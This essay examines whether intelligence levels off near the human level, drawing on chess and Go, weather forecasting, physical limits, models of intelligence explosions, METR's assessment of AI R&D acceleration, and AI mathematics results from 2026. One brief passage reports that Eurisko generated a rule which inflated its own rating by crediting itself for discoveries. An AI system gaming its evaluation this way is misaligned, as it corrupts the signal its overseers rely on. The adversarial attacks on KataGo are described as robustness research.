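This result supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the AI was no more persuasive than a coached expert once it had to write like one, but it counts against their claim that human slowness rarely matters. In a written conversation, a person's typing and reading speed limited how persuasive she could be, so a faster system could be more persuasive.

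Their actual prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests, and they had complained that earlier experiments asked people only to change an opinion or give up a small bonus. In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Donating cost people money, but people often give to charity willingly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, treats both predictions as falsified or soon to be, but the donation experiment can't establish that for persuasion against self-interest.

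Tadepalli also finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on a large scale outside experiments, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that present systems out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Experimental results may not carry over because participants have agreed to have the conversation, while a voter can close the chat window. Getting someone's attention may be the harder part of persuasion, and there are few measurements of how close anyone is to the limit of that skill.

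### Is reliable information scarce?

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues more generally, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), that computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, programming and proving theorems. But most decisions, he writes, concern people, markets, ecosystems or the weather, which are uncertain by nature. Reliable information about them is limited, so extra reasoning soon brings diminishing returns. For example, no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has data on the changing feelings and circumstances that lead to it.

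He is right that reasoning cannot extract information that the evidence does not contain. But the prediction in the crime example is far beyond people too, so the example does not show that people are near the limit of what crime data can reveal. Sotala likewise argues that prediction in general has limits, but that nothing about them implies humans are close to reaching them.

Whether people are close to the limit of a task depends on how much of the evidence they use. A gambler at an honest roulette wheel has very little useful evidence and can easily use all of it. A doctor may have a patient's scans, genome and medical history, along with the records of a million similar patients, and can read only a small fraction of them. Heylighen himself expects neural networks to find patterns in such data that people have missed, for instance in the molecular causes of cancer.

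### Chess and Go

Games show how much room can lie above the best human beings without their knowing it. People had studied chess for centuries before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and nobody could have learned from human games alone how much better it was possible to play. In 2023, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the chess program Stockfish had an Elo rating of 3545 and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, had 2839. The gap is 706 points, which gives Carlsen an expected score of

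1 / (1 + 10^(706/400)) ≈ 0.017

A draw counts as half a point, so in a hundred games he could expect three or four draws and no wins.

The figure is approximate, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs and people earn theirs against people. The two groups play each other so rarely that a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. But even if the true gap were 200 points smaller, Carlsen would score only about 5 points in a hundred games.

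Understanding AI's essay accepts that programs can keep improving at chess, but argues that chess is a misleading example. Its rules are simple and the players can see everything, so a program can look dozens of moves ahead, whereas a company launching a product cannot calculate how customers will respond. This is a fair reason not to expect a similar gap in every field, so the task account has to be checked one task at a time. A plateau among human experts does not show that they are close to perfect, because chess experts also reached a plateau when they were not.

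Nobody knows exactly how far chess programs are from perfect play. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. The full game starts with 32 pieces and has more than 10^44 possible positions, far too many to work through this way. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, but no one has proved it.

If they are right, the best programs may already be close to the limit. These programs draw with each other so often from the usual starting position that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from lopsided openings. Suppose a perfect player won one game in ten against the best program and drew the other nine. It would score 55 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points. In that case, the best program would already have covered nearly all the distance between Carlsen and perfect play.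 From more difficult positions, a perfect player's advantage could be much larger.

Go has more than 10^170 possible positions, and researchers have solved it only on very small boards. The best Go programs are clearly not perfect. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, which researchers used to grade the professionals' moves. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, mainly by exploiting KataGo's poor judgement of stones that form a ring, though amateurs could easily beat the new program. KataGo may be close to perfect in ordinary positions, but these games show that it has serious weaknesses in others.

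### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Weather forecasting is one of the few tasks whose limit scientists have tried to calculate. In the 1960s Edward Lorenz and other meteorologists measured how quickly model runs drifted apart when they started from slightly different conditions. Their work led to the common estimate that no one can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead.

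If small errors always doubled every two days, there would be no fixed limit to how far ahead we could forecast. Halving the error in the initial measurements would extend a forecast by two days, and cutting it to a thousandth would extend it by about twenty. However, Sotala notes that for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements.

Lorenz argued in 1969 that each halving of the measurement error extends a weather forecast by less than the one before, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. If the first halving adds two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, all the halvings together add less than four days, however good the measurements become.

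When Lorenz made this argument, useful forecasts fell far short of two weeks. Better satellites, models and computers have since extended their range by roughly a day per decade. Heylighen lists the weather among intrinsically uncertain systems, but forecasts still had room to improve steadily for half a century.

The two-week estimate is now in doubt. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported that they had used GraphCast, a neural network weather model, to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would have improved its forecasts. With the best changes, the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. No forecaster could have made these forecasts in advance, because the search used the weather that followed. The changes also helped a different model much less, so they were partly correcting GraphCast's mistakes, and the smallest errors may grow more slowly in a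 neural network than in the real atmosphere. The experiment therefore does not establish a new limit, but it shows that an estimate of a limit depends on the model used to make it, even in a field with good physics and plentiful data.

### Physical limits

Some limits apply to every possible learner. No signal can travel faster than light, for example, so a very large computer has to wait for messages from its distant parts. This limit is far above the human level. Even the fastest nerve signals need a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time.

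Computing also requires a minimum amount of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^(−21) joules of heat. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could erase nearly 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The highest estimate of the brain's computation given earlier was 10^17 operations a second, about 70,000 times lower. Each operation may erase many bits, so the real gap could be smaller. But machines aren't limited to 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

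### Experiments

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone could solve problems such as ageing. He argues that no one could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it.

Understanding AI gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials to find a good light-bulb filament. When its author put this kind of objection to Nick Bostrom, Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer might choose a design that works under a wide range of conditions and so needs less testing.

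Both can be right. If a better theory of materials had ruled out nine in ten of Edison's 1,600 candidate filaments, he would still have had to test 160. If he could have devised tests that each ruled out half of the remaining candidates, eleven would have been enough to find the best one. Such tests may not have existed, but people do not usually know how few experiments a problem requires, so they cannot assume that they are near the minimum. The time an experiment takes limits how fast any learner can improve, but not the level it eventually reaches. A machine may reach this limit on speed very soon after it passes people at reasoning.

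### Undecidable and hard problems

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This limit is absolute, and it also applies to people if a computer could in principle do everything a brain does. But progress on particular cases can continue indefinitely. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians finished settling the question for all five-state Turing machines of the simplest kind, a problem that dates from the 1960s. Among those that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps.

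Other problems have solutions that a computer could find only through an impossibly long search. Heylighen points out that searching for the best possible 500-word answer to a question would take more particles than the universe contains. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 texts of that length. People still write good answers without examining even a million of these texts. A machine couldn't find the best answer either, but we can infer little from that about how much better than a person it could write.

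Researchers have also been wrong about which problems are hard. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether any set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three choices. With n choices there are 2^n combinations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that the time needed for the hardest cases grows by at least some fixed percentage with every added choice. Computer scientists relied on it for over two decades to argue that many other problems were also hard.

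In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding faster algorithms. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone might eventually be able to launch such AI runs for a few dollars if computing costs keep falling. As a simpler example than the real algorithms, one that took 2^√n steps for n yes-or-no choices would need about a million steps for 400 choices, whereas checking every combination would take about 10^120.

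A faster method for 3-SAT does not make every such problem easy. The new algorithms may still be too slow to use, and the P versus NP question, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, is still open. Most computer scientists have long expected the answer to be no, in which case some problems will remain hard for every learner. But the Exponential Time Hypothesis was based partly on people's failure to find a faster method, and the machine-checked proof shows that one exists.

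### Does intelligence approach an asymptote?

In 2025 Arle proposed that intelligence approaches an asymptote, a level it gets ever closer to but never passes. This is true on some scales. No agent can score higher than AIXI on the Legg–Hutter measure, and no forecaster can have a lower average Brier score than the irreducible error. Other scales, such as the length of the longest proof a system can find, have no obvious maximum. Testing the thesis therefore requires specifying a scale first.

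An argument for a ceiling must also say where the ceiling is. Kelly notes that temperature, space and speed all seem to be finite, and asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence. But a finite limit can be far above human performance. Light travels about 24 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. Stockfish's rating provides the evidence Kelly asks for in chess, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments provide it in written persuasion. In forecasting, people may be near the maximum, at least with the information now available to them.

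It is hard to tell from a curve that is still rising where it will level off. Genewein and colleagues expect the growth of AI to follow an S-shaped curve eventually, as growth in finite systems usually does, but they say nobody knows where it will start to flatten. In the simplest S-shaped curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the distance to the ceiling has been covered. A system at 1 percent of its ceiling grows 99 percent as fast as it would with no ceiling, and a system at 0.01 percent grows 99.99 percent as fast. The first can still grow a hundredfold and the second ten-thousandfold, yet their growth rates differ by only about 1 percent, which is less than the error in any existing measurement of AI progress.

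## Whether groups and self-redesign escape the limits of one learner

Physics has kept advancing for centuries even though individual physicists eventually stop improving. Hall bases his main reply to the human plateau on this difference. A person learns slowly, can hold only so much knowledge, and grows old and dies, whereas a scientific community carries on with new members. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. He argues that if engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can also build one that works like a whole scientific community, which would have no fixed ceiling even if each of its parts did.

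A community can also get around the stubbornness that Hall admits might trap even an immortal scholar. Its members favour different kinds of explanation, so one may pursue an idea that the others would never consider. Hall's example is Alfred Wegener, who argued against orthodox geologists that continents drift. A thousand copies of one orthodox geologist would lack this advantage. Sutskever gives a similar reason for expecting diminishing returns from identical copies.

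But modern science is only a few centuries old, and its progress may still level off. A machine that only matched a scientific community would also fall short of superintelligence, which means outperforming large groups of experts. To do that, it would have to be larger, faster or better organised than existing communities.

### Cumulative culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their achievements less to individual intelligence than to learning from one another. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills, starving in the Australian interior, ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people lived on. They did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and they grew weaker and died. The Yandruwandha had inherited their method, which no single person had to have worked out alone.

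Culture can also be lost. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the mainland more than 10,000 years ago, and the islanders later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Henrich explained this in 2004 with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group:

change in average skill per generation = s × (0.58 + ln N) − c

Here N is the number of learners, c is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and s measures how much the copies vary. A larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is further above average. If c is seven times s, average skill rises only in groups of more than about 600 people. Some archaeologists dispute the Tasmanian case and think the simpler tools suited the islanders' way of life.

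In this model a larger group may still reach a plateau. If skills become harder to copy as they grow more complicated, c rises until it cancels the gains. When c rises steadily with skill, each tenfold increase in population raises the plateau by only a fixed amount. Machines that copied each other perfectly would reduce c to zero, but their copies would not vary, so s would also be zero and the machines would need another source of new ideas.

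### Ideas get harder to find

Science has also kept advancing partly because more and more people work on it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, so effort had to double roughly every ten years.

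Thorstad cites similar declines elsewhere. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and a better fisherman does not change how many are left. He grants that artificial researchers would have one advantage in mastering the growing body of knowledge that human researchers have to learn before they can add to it.

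This is strong evidence that a community of fixed size would slow down, but it does not establish a ceiling. Transistor counts grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. With a constant number of chip researchers, progress would have been much slower, but nothing in the data suggests it would have stopped.

### Multiplying artificial researchers

Developers can copy artificial researchers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a given AI workload by three quarters every year, so a fixed budget would buy twice as many artificial researchers every six months. By comparison, research effort had to double only every ten years to sustain Moore's law. If investment also grows and the past decade's trends continue for another ten years, developers could run more than eight billion AI systems for every one they can run today. However,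 they may use much of that computing power for larger models instead of more copies.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that such swarms would add less than these numbers suggest. More agents can solve many problems sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, their advantage shrinks very quickly on harder problems and may disappear. He also cites OpenAI's figures, which show that the tokens AI models processed per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship were a power law, another tenfold increase in tokens would bring only about 25 percent more experiments.

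The OpenAI figures are an imperfect test, because the number of experiments also depends on how many computers are free to run them, and the experiments may have improved. As a possible counterexample, the introduction to Naam's essay mentions that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. That success does not show how well a smaller group would have done.

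Agents may also become better at working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many groups of agents cooperate only because their prompts tell them how, and expects developers to train them to cooperate instead. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, however, argues that more agents bring more friction and repetition. Human organisations have the same problem, and took a long time to develop laboratories, journals and peer review. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* concludes that forecasters need to know how quickly the supply of research effort is growing and how quickly the ability to use more of it at once is improving.

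### A learner that redesigns itself

A group of artificial researchers could study how to build better artificial researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord analyses this feedback loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many researchers use:

dA/dt = k·A^r

A is the system's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent r determines how much a more capable system speeds up the next improvement. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement. The speed less than doubles if r is below 1 and more than doubles if r is above 1.

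Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 1.9 years | 14 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 17 hours | 2 years |

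Capability grows linearly when r is 0 and exponentially when r is 1. When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that capability becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. This happens after two years for r = 2 and after about 15 years for r = 1.1.

Over ten doublings, the results for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 differ by only a factor of two, and they become completely different only much later. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers already know the form of the equation.

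Capability has no ceiling in any row of the table, even the first, because the equation leaves out whatever would eventually stop the growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literally infinite result. The logistic equation, which gives the S-shaped curve described earlier, adds a ceiling, K:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Ord suggests that growth faster than exponential could end in a similar way. A system might run out of improvements, or become so complicated that further changes do more harm than good. In the second case, it would stop before reaching the best possible design.

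Thorstad gives a warning from demography. In 1960 researchers fitted an explosive growth curve to the world's population, and it predicted an infinite population by 2026. The curve had described the past well, but the growth rate fell, and Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at about 11 billion.

### Why the time per round matters

The equation also assumes that a system benefits from every improvement immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time".

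Suppose each round adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, the system reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. Capability grows much faster than exponentially, but if every round takes six months, it is still finite after any number of years. The equation dA/dt = A², which has no delay between rounds, would make capability infinite after one year.

To reach a singularity, a system would have to complete infinitely many rounds of self-redesign in a finite time. Rounds lasting one year, six months, three months and so on would all fit into two years, but rounds lasting one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on would not fit into any finite time, because their total grows without limit. If the rounds shorten fast enough, the system reaches a singularity even if each round adds only one point of capability.

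Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Replacing the technology that prints chips can take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but Ord expects it to run out of useful changes quickly if the model stays the same.

He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while rounds of improvement get shorter, continue at a steady exponential rate once they reach their minimum length, and slow near the ceiling. If each round improves a model by 50 percent and takes a year, capability grows 1.5-fold a year. If AI shortens the rounds to a month, capability grows about 130-fold a year. Progress could therefore be very rapid without a singularity, and the lack of one would not keep AI near the human level.

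### Where self-redesign would stop

Ord distinguishes a limit on intelligence itself from a limit on intelligence per unit of resources. The first applies to a perfect reasoner with all the resources it could want. Such a reasoner would still have to run experiments, could lose a game to an opponent with a large enough advantage, and could not predict some chaotic systems.

The second limit is how much intelligence a given amount of matter, energy and computing power can support. A system that reached it could still become more intelligent by acquiring more resources, but not by redesigning itself. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so the system may gain a great deal by expanding beyond the Sun. But the journeys would take a very long time, and even at a constant speed, the number of stars within reach would grow only as the cube of time.

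A particular line of machines may stop much lower. Ord lists the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, along with flaws in the first system that could stall the whole process. These correspond closely to the hardware, design and data accounts of the human plateau. A machine can change its design by rewriting its own learning algorithm, but doing so does not give it new observations of the world.

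### Thorstad and Forethought

Thorstad's other objections apply before any of these limits is reached. He argues that a claim as large as AI systems rapidly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also expects bottlenecks. A program that can speed up nine-tenths of its work without limit, but not the rest, can never run more than ten times as fast. AI research also needs energy, factories and materials, which he does not expect to become thousands of times cheaper overnight.

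These objections are weaker against the more modest claim that a system could outperform the best groups of experts without becoming a million times more intelligent than they are. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent research from going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

Economists have a model in which the two forces compete:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, as Naam thinks happens in swarms. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If A is the efficiency of AI software and AI systems do all the research, doubling A doubles L on the same computers. Putting this into the equation gives Ord's r = 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

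Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates which force is stronger by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Its best guess is that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every ten months, so efficiency has doubled about 1.6 times for each doubling of staff. In this model, any ratio above 1 implies acceleration, because each doubling of efficiency would supply more new labour than the next doubling requires.

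The same calculation for Moore's law gives a ratio of about 5, since transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled only about four times. Thorstad uses these data against an explosion, but they would imply one if every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research labour available.

Thorstad rejects that last assumption. Both sides agree that ideas get harder to find, but Forethought models a doubling of software efficiency as a doubling of the number of researchers. Thorstad thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than computing capacity and that other inputs would hold research back. Forethought considers two such obstacles, the fixed number of computers for experiments and the months it takes to train a new model, and argues that better algorithms would speed up both experiments and training. But its ratio comes from years when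 companies were also buying far more computers. If those computers produced some of the progress, the ratio overstates the contribution of research labour.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to become cheaper to run on tasks it can already do and to take over new research tasks quickly enough. Otherwise the tasks left to people slow research down.

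The ratio for new tasks is 3.45, well above 1, while the ratio for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out any shortage of computers for training and experiments, which is one of the main points in dispute.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Researchers at METR (2026) consider several possible bottlenecks but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

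### What AI companies' data showed in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

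METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

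The headline figure for the size of the effect is uncertain. Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how it reached its conclusions.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation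 leads to superintelligence within a year.

Figures on code are harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree.

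*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number to distinguish faster progress from the start of an explosion. Improvements compound when the number is above 1, and their effects fade when it is below 1. This works like the threshold for Turing's supercritical mind. The rate of progress can double while the number is still below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

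According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that AI progress has accelerated but that each further step takes more resources than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which AI must keep accelerating progress without any growth in computing power or human labour. No company has published such an experiment, and the leading companies have been adding both computing power and labour.

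## Whether AI systems stop at the human level

Machines offer a test of the four accounts of the human plateau, because engineers can change a machine in ways that nobody can change a person. For example, nobody can give a doctor a second brain, or make her repeat her career with better feedback, to find out what held her back.

| Account | What it predicts for machines |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Larger and faster systems level off higher, and pass people once they are large enough |
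| Design | Systems with a flawed way of learning stall, and a better one raises the plateau |
| Data | Systems that only imitate people stop near the human level, while systems with reliable feedback of their own pass it |
| Task | Systems stop near the best people, however large, well designed or well taught they are |

Only the task account implies that machines will stop where people do whatever engineers change.

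### Programs that ran out of steam

Early experience suggested that machines would stop far below people. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat completed AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematics. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 rules of thumb, such as examining extreme cases. By altering its concepts and trying them on examples, it arrived at multiplication, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its discoveries then dwindled because its rules of thumb, which had suited sets, were poor guides to the concepts it had reached.

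Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could change its rules of thumb as well. Lenat won national championships of a space-battle game in 1981 and 1982 with fleets Eurisko had helped design, though he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the first victory. Eurisko stalled too. One rule it generated got a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable.

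Hall says that people who call unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy" mention AM and Eurisko most often, although these programs came closer than any others to the kind of learning researchers wanted. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why the programs stalled in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983). AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp. Lisp resembles mathematical notation so closely that a small change to a short program often produced another meaningful idea. Changes to long programs usually produced nonsense.

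Suppose one change in ten leaves a program meaningful. If an idea needs three changes at once, the result will be meaningful one time in a thousand, and if it needs six, one time in a million. A computer a thousand times as fast could therefore reach only those ideas that need up to three more changes. More computing power would have raised this plateau very little, which fits the design account.

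### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, learned Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe its training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

1. A neural network examines a position and gives each possible move a probability. It also estimates the chance of winning.
2. Before each move, the program explores about 1,600 continuations, following the promising ones furthest. This search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
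3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network plays the next games. Its searches now start from better guesses, so they find better moves again.

AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself, so it always had an equally strong opponent that could expose its mistakes, whereas a human champion soon runs out of such opponents.

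A first version overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training, and after three days it won a match against it by 100 games to 0. Google DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days:

| Days of training | Level reached | Approximate Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,700 |
| 21 | The program that beat Ke Jie in 2017 | 4,900 |
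| 40 | Above every earlier version | 5,200 |

The network gained more than 60 points a day between day 3 and day 21, but fewer than 20 a day after that. Most of this flattening comes from the linear time axis, as it did for the surgical residents. Each doubling of training time added roughly 400 points in the first period and 350 in the second.

Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on games played by human experts. This network was much stronger at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught network overtook it within a day. The two networks had the same size and structure, so this is good evidence for the data account. Training on human games limited the network's strength in a way that training on games it generated and scored itself did not.

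AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any person, after four hours of training. After another five hours of training, it played Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing 839, a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Its improvement had clearly flattened, but far above the human level, and the many draws suggest that there may have been little room left to improve at chess.

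Andy Jones (2021) found a way to tell whether a program has stopped improving because of the game or because of its own limits. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, he trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used boards small enough for a perfect opponent to exist. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 Elo points until the programs reached perfect play. On these small boards, at least, they levelled off because no better play was possible. Each extra row and column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven.

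A program can learn a lot from games it plays against itself. Its computing power is limited, so working through the consequences of the rules can teach it something new. An observer with unlimited computing power could deduce perfect play from the rules alone, so by the usual measures of information, self-play adds nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of those measures partly to their assumption that the observer has such power.

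### The weaknesses of superhuman programs

KataGo also learned through self-play, but it lost nearly every game to an opponent trained to exploit its misjudgement of ring-shaped groups. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the opponent's method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, with no help from a computer during play.

The data account offers an explanation. KataGo learned from games between copies of itself, and copies of a strong program rarely build such rings. If that were the whole explanation, showing it more rings should have cured the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

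| Defence | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

A person who understands why a surrounded group is in danger can recognise that danger in shapes she has never seen. The programs seem to have learned something narrower, which suggests that the cause is their design as well as their data. They can therefore play far better than people on average but worse than amateurs in particular positions, so even within one game there may be no single answer to whether a system has passed "the human level".

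### Mathematics in 2026

AI systems have settled problems that specialists had worked on for decades. They did so within a year of November 2025, when the forum essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked why language models had produced trillions of words but not one correct new idea in any academic field. The essay concluded that larger models would do little better.

One was the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of 100 points has 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid has 180. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated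 reasoning* (2026).

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof and a version for the proof checker Lean. The company had the Lean version ready a day after the models found the argument.

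Genewein and colleagues list further results, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. They also mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean.

These results are strong evidence against a ceiling at the human level in mathematics. A whole field had failed to prove local smoothing for 35 years before the models did it. Their success shows that the problem was beyond only the people who had tried it, whereas the task account would have put it beyond any reasoner. We know less about how good the models are on a typical open problem, because companies publish the successes and seldom list the problems on which their models made no progress.

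### Longer tasks

METR extends the comparison to software by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon of the best public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. The later figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

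The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already reported this pace. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing budgets, but growth had not slowed by November.

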